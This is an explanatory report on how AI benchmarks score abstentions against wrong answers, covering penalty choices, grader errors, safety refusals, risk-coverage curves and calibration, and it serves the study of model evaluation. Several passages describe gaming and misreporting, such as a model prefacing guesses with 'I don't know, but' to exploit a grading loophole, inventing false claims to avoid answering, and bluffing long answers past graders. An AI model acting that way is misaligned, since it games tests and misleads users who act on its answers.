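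Epoch AI's composite index treats abstentions the way its component benchmarks do. For tests that other organizations run, Epoch AI takes scores from the official leaderboards where possible, and those leaderboards usually count an abstention as a failure. For one component, SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI instructs models to guess, which removes most abstentions.

The index corrects for random guessing on multiple-choice tests, but a model that abstains still scores lower on average than if it had guessed. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its adjusted score is (60 − 25)/75, or 47%. If it guessed at random on the 20 questions it declined, it could expect five more correct answers and an adjusted score of 53%.

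The next table compares how the rankings treat abstentions.

| Ranking | Rules as of | Does declining score the same as a wrong answer in the main ranking? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | June 2025 | Yes, except on WildBench | None for abstention |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2025 (discontinued) | Yes | None for abstention |
| SWE-bench | 2025 | Yes | None for abstention |
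| Humanity's Last Exam | Late 2026 | Yes | Calibration error beside the score |
| FACTS | December 2025 | Yes | Hedging rate and attempted accuracy for the closed-book task |
| Epoch AI's composite index | 2026 | Usually | None for abstention |
| AA Intelligence Index | November 2026 | No, in a component worth 5% | Separate AA-Omniscience tables |
| AA-Omniscience | December 2026 | No | Tables of accuracy and hallucination rate |

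Only the last two rankings are designed to separate errors from abstentions, and both belong to Artificial Analysis. Adoption therefore depends heavily on one company, which has already changed the weights twice.

Press coverage has not always explained these metrics correctly. The DeepLearning.AI article on version 4.0 defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be right under that definition because they add up to more than 100%. A reader who relied on the definition would think the model was wrong about twice as often as it was.

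### Can a side benchmark outweigh accuracy?

Kalai and colleagues doubt that new hallucination benchmarks are enough to change how developers train models, because even an ideal benchmark competes with many established tests that penalize responses that express uncertainty.

The Intelligence Index's weights allow an estimate of the tradeoff. Suppose a model gets 50 of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines ten. Its developer then makes it more cautious, so that it loses seven correct answers and avoids 30 errors, the same ratio as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5. The model's accuracy falls to 43% and its hallucination rate drops from 80% to about 18%. Its composite score loses 0.7 points on accuracy and gains 3.1 on the non-hallucination rate, a net gain of 2.4.

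The other evaluations make up 85% of the index, so the gain would disappear if the model's new caution also lowered its scores on them by an average of three points. A 5% component can therefore reward a model for abstaining more on questions of fact, but only if the model doesn't also become slightly more likely to give up on other tasks.

A model that learns to abstain on one benchmark may not abstain on others. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to say that they don't know, while the Humanity's Last Exam prompt asks for an answer and a confidence figure. A model could learn to abstain only when invited to, and keep its scores elsewhere. That would weaken the argument against side benchmarks, but it would also make a lower hallucination rate less useful to people whose questions don't include such an invitation.

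Google's models are the best evidence that developers can reduce errors while most leaderboards still reward guessing. Their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience fell from about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for two Gemini 4 models, although the questions changed in between. The rates fell even though Google's own FACTS Score gives no credit for abstaining. The drop followed the launch of AA-Omniscience and its addition to the Intelligence Index, so the ranking may have contributed, but customer demand could explain it equally well.

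By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% in April, three months after that measure entered the composite. The established tests have also been slow to change. Questions in Humanity's Last Exam were corrected and replaced over a year, but the official grading prompt still has no separate label for abstentions.

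## What counts as declining, and what an error should cost

Two benchmarks that both separate errors from abstentions can still give different results for the same model. Some of the difference comes from the questions, and the rest comes from how the designers choose to ask them, which responses they count as abstentions, and how many points they deduct for an error.

### One model, many abstention rates

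GPT-5-mini's abstention rate ranges from 1.5% to 67.6% in results from Kalai and colleagues, Haas and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Artificial Analysis.

| Benchmark | Instruction about guessing | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | None reported | 67.6 |
| SimpleQA | None | 63.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified | None reported | 59.6 |
| AA-Omniscience (medium effort, March 2026) | Advice to admit ignorance | 44.8, including partial answers |
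| SimpleQA | Order to guess | 1.5 |

The two SimpleQA runs used the same questions, so the instruction explains the fall from 63.2% to 1.5%. The AA-Omniscience figure is harder to interpret. Its prompt encourages models to abstain, yet GPT-5-mini abstained less on it than on benchmarks without that encouragement, perhaps because the questions cover different subjects. Wang and colleagues also found that stating penalties did not change the model's abstention rate much.

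The style of the questions may matter too. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of SimpleQA's questions but only 14% of those in FACTS Parametric, some of which look like search queries ("kevin abstract hometown"). Its net score was 0.07 on SimpleQA and −0.25 on FACTS Parametric.

Translating a question can change whether a model answers it. In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) tested models on 938 questions about Korean culture, in both Korean and English. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B declined 0.2% of the questions in Korean and 40.5% in English. Its accuracy also rose, from 15.6% to 27.2%, and its net score went from −0.69 to −0.05. HCX SEED 14B, from the Korean company Naver, also abstained more in English (44.9%, against 6.1% in Korean), but its accuracy fell from 31.6% to 8.5%. Google's Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained in either language.

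An abstention rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Anyone choosing a model for a product would do better to test it with the product's instructions, in the language its users speak.

### "I don't know, but it could be ..."

Jackson and colleagues instruct AA-Omniscience's grader to label a response "not attempted" if it indicates that the model doesn't know the answer, even when it also names possible answers. In their example, the response lists Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possible originators of the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Ginet.

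Other benchmarks have different rules. The next table gives the most likely label for this response and two variations on it, based on each benchmark's written instructions.

| After professing ignorance, the model names | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman or Ginet | Error | Abstention | Abstention |
| Only Ginet | Correct | Correct | Abstention |
| Only Goldman | Error | Error | Abstention |

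AA-Omniscience's rule gives a model credit for admitting doubt, but a model could exploit this by beginning every doubtful answer with "I don't know, but". It would never lose a point on those answers, while users would still see a name and might act on it. The two SimpleQA rules close this loophole when the answer gives a single name, but they give the model no credit for warning the user. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three labels are deliberately simple, and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

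Some models decline to answer by making a false claim. One question in SimpleQA Verified is how many years Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*. A model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number, but the reference answer is seven. Haas and colleagues call this kind of reply a soft refusal, and added examples to their grading prompt so that the grader would consistently treat it as an abstention. Ko and colleagues count a false claim that no record exists as an error, since the model has invented a reason for not answering. They also count vague answers as errors. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information from a model's context in its parameters, instead labels an answer "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim.

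Imprecise numbers cause similar disagreements. For the heating value of coal coke, AA-Omniscience gives no points for an answer of 25 when the reference is 24.8. SimpleQA's original prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so 25 would probably be an error. Google's revision allows a margin of about 1% for many measurements, so 25 would be correct. If an error loses 1 point, the same answer could score 0, −1 or 1 under these three rules, respectively.

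### Grader mistakes

A clear rule helps only if the grader follows it. Ko and colleagues found that OpenAI's original grading prompt led the grader to label too many responses as abstentions, including irrelevant answers and gibberish. On responses from one model, HCX SEED 14B with reasoning, the grader agreed with human experts 75.27% of the time when the choice was between an error and an abstention. After they added counterexamples to the prompt, agreement rose to 97.58%.

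Confusing errors with abstentions doesn't affect accuracy, but it can greatly affect a penalized score. Each error mislabelled as an abstention removes a penalty of L points. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10, and the grader mislabels 12 of the errors as abstentions. The grader has then labelled 38 of the 50 wrong or declined responses correctly (76%). Accuracy remains 50%, but the net score rises from 0.10 to 0.22. With an error penalty of 9, the score rises from −3.10 to −2.02.

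Wei and colleagues had disagreed with only two of the 300 SimpleQA grades they read, so a grader that works well on one set of models and questions may work badly on another. Cheng and colleagues try to reduce mistakes by averaging three grades for each response and letting the grader answer "unknown" when it can't tell whether the response matches the reference. Kalai and colleagues warn that graders in mathematics sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Accepting these answers rewards bluffing even if the scoring rule is designed not to.

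### Refusing for safety

A model may also withhold an answer because the subject is judged dangerous. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic used separate programs called classifiers to screen every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most evaluators used Anthropic's API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

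Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published results for both methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The gap of nearly 38 points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. On Vals AI's overall index, scores under the two methods differed by only about 0.2 points.

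The higher GPQA score includes another model's knowledge, and the lower one counts blocked questions as failures, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows. The classifiers blocked those questions before Fable 5 received them, so a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer.

Safety refusals can make a model look better at recognizing its own ignorance. AA-Omniscience's grading prompt labels both refusals and admissions of ignorance "not attempted". Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and safeguards then block 20 of those answers at random, leaving 56 correct answers and 24 errors. Its net score falls from 0.40 to 0.32, but its hallucination rate, the share of errors among responses that were not correct, improves from 100% to 55%.

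A separate label for safety refusals would avoid this confusion. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, similarly reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone (22.8% passed) and those where Opus 4.8 took over (17.6%).

### How many points to subtract

Once the labels are settled, the ranking can still depend on the penalty. In this invented example, three models answer the same 100 questions.

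| | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 45 | 19 |
| Errors | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Score, L = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.425 | 0.185 |
| Score, L = 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Score, L = 9 | −1.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each penalty puts a different model first: Model E at 0.5, Model F at 1 and Model G at 9.

The right penalty depends on what happens after each kind of response. Let v_c, v_a and v_e be the value to the user of a correct answer, an abstention and an error. Subtracting v_a from each value and dividing by v_c − v_a puts a correct answer at 1 and an abstention at 0. An error is then at −L, where

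L = (v_a − v_e)/(v_c − v_a).

For example, a clerk needs the date of a contract. A correct answer takes no further time, but if the model abstains, the clerk spends two minutes finding the file, and a wrong date leads to an hour of corrections. L is then (60 − 2)/2 = 29, and the clerk should want an answer only if it is at least 97% likely to be right. If the file is in a distant archive and takes half an hour to find, L falls to 30/30 = 1 and the threshold to 50%, because finding the date without the model takes longer while a wrong date still leads to an hour of corrections.

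A model with a good search tool should usually decline to answer from memory more readily than a model without one, because it can easily look up the answer. The size and direction of an error can also matter, but a single penalty is the same for every wrong answer.

### The risk-coverage curve

With a risk-coverage curve, researchers don't have to choose a single error penalty in advance. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or 1 minus correct given attempted. To draw the curve, a researcher has the model answer every question, ranks the answers by confidence, and calculates the risk for the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized this approach in 2010, building on Chow's tradeoff between errors and rejections.

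Models E, F and G could be the same model with three different confidence thresholds. Suppose it gets 60 of the 100 questions right if it answers them all.

| Coverage | Errors | Risk | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% | Model G |
| 50% | 5 | 10% | Model F |
| 80% | 22 | 27.5% | Model E |
| 100% | 40 | 40% | Always answers |

The earlier ranking then compares thresholds, not knowledge or the ability to recognize doubtful answers. The curve also gives the penalized score at any penalty:

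score = coverage × [1 − (1 + L) × risk].

A user can choose the point where this is highest, or decide what risk is acceptable and accept the coverage that comes with it.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why a single score can't identify which model is better at abstaining. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors, but the second answers more questions correctly. The second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. The researchers therefore compare the models' error rates at the same coverage, the share of questions answered.

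Drawing a full curve requires an answer to every question and a confidence score that ranks the answers. A model that decides for itself when to abstain provides only one point on the curve. Stating several penalties in the prompt could add more points, but many models barely respond to them. Retraining may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, using TruthRL, a method that uses the net score as its reward, and found that coverage hardly changed.

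The curve also depends on where the confidence score comes from. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares several sources on multiple-choice questions. At 80% coverage on a science test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 36.9% error rate when the researchers ranked its answers by average word probability, and 27.1% when they had the model check its own answers. With the error rate capped at 10%, self-checking raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. On a test of common misconceptions, self-checking made the ranking worse for some other models.

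A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised coverage on the trivia set TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine results at two thresholds, 65% and 85%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector again beat the filter but scored lower than abstaining on every question.

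### Better answers or better abstention?

Since a net score can rise through knowledge alone, Zhang and colleagues separate better answering from better abstention by comparing a model's answers before and after they apply an abstention method. For coverage c,

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original error rate with no abstentions. G_ans measures better answering. It takes the number of wrong answers made right, subtracts the number of right answers made wrong, and divides that difference by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures better abstention as the share of declined questions that the model had originally answered wrongly.

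The model in the last table makes 40 errors if it answers everything. At 50% coverage it declines 50 questions, 35 of which it would have got wrong. Its risk is 0.4/0.5 − 0 − 0.7, or 10%. If training corrects three of the five remaining errors, G_ans becomes 3/50 and the risk drops to 4%, even though the model declines the same questions.

The researchers used this formula to find out why TruthRL works. They compared it with filters applied to the original models, using three models and three sets of questions. On average, the original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined. For the best filter, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, the figure was 84.6%. For a simpler filter based on word probabilities, it was 59.5%. TruthRL is meant to teach models when to abstain, but its remaining advantage over the best filter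 came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. At the same coverage, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, though TruthRL did at least as well in 10 of the 27 comparisons.

### Calibration error measures something else

Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, may seem like a more direct test of whether a model knows its limits. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions where it claims 50% confidence. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Humanity's Last Exam paper from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. A model with that accuracy would get the same calibration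 error if it claimed about 75% confidence in every answer.

Kalai and colleagues use two examples to show that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly with the same confidence has a calibration error of 100%. The first model's net score is −1 and the second's is 1. A confidence figure can still be useful, but some users will ignore it, and Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers.

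A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to withhold. Conversely, a model that states 99% confidence in all its correct answers and 90% in all its errors is badly calibrated if it makes many errors, yet a threshold of 95% would remove every error. Calibration matters to people who take the stated percentage at face value, but a risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

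### Long answers and search

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested whether models answer short factual questions as accurately within a longer request as they do separately. They asked 16 open models for 3,000 facts, first one at a time and then in groups of five.

Nearly every model was either right on both versions or wrong on both for 73% to 78% of the facts. If a model had 40% accuracy on each version and the results were unrelated, they would match 52% of the time. Short questions therefore help predict errors in longer answers, but far from perfectly. Almost all the models were less accurate on the longer requests, where average accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

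The models had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also graded answers only as correct or incorrect, so their results don't show whether a model that abstains on a short question will also leave a doubtful claim out of a long answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) likewise finds that longer responses have a smaller share of correct claims.

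Cheng and colleagues' results for FACTS let us compare answering from memory with answering using a search engine. The table shows errors, abstentions and net scores per hundred questions for six of their 15 models. The number of errors is 100 minus correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory: errors | Memory: abstentions | Memory: net score | Search: errors | Search: abstentions | Search: net score |
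|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 1 | 54 | 12 | 4 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 2 | 28 | 24 | 13 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13 | 25 | 13 | 9 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 4 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 68 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 | 14 | −25 | 10 | 17 | 63 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 12th of the 15 models on net score when answering from memory and third when it can search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from second to 12th. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between net scores from memory and with search is only about 0.25, and the correlation between error shares is about 0.3. Abstention rates are much more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.8, so models that often declined to answer from memory also tended to decline after searching.

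The two tests use different questions, which probably explains part of the change in rank. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and chose some of the others because earlier Gemini models had failed them even with search. This may have put Google's models at a disadvantage.
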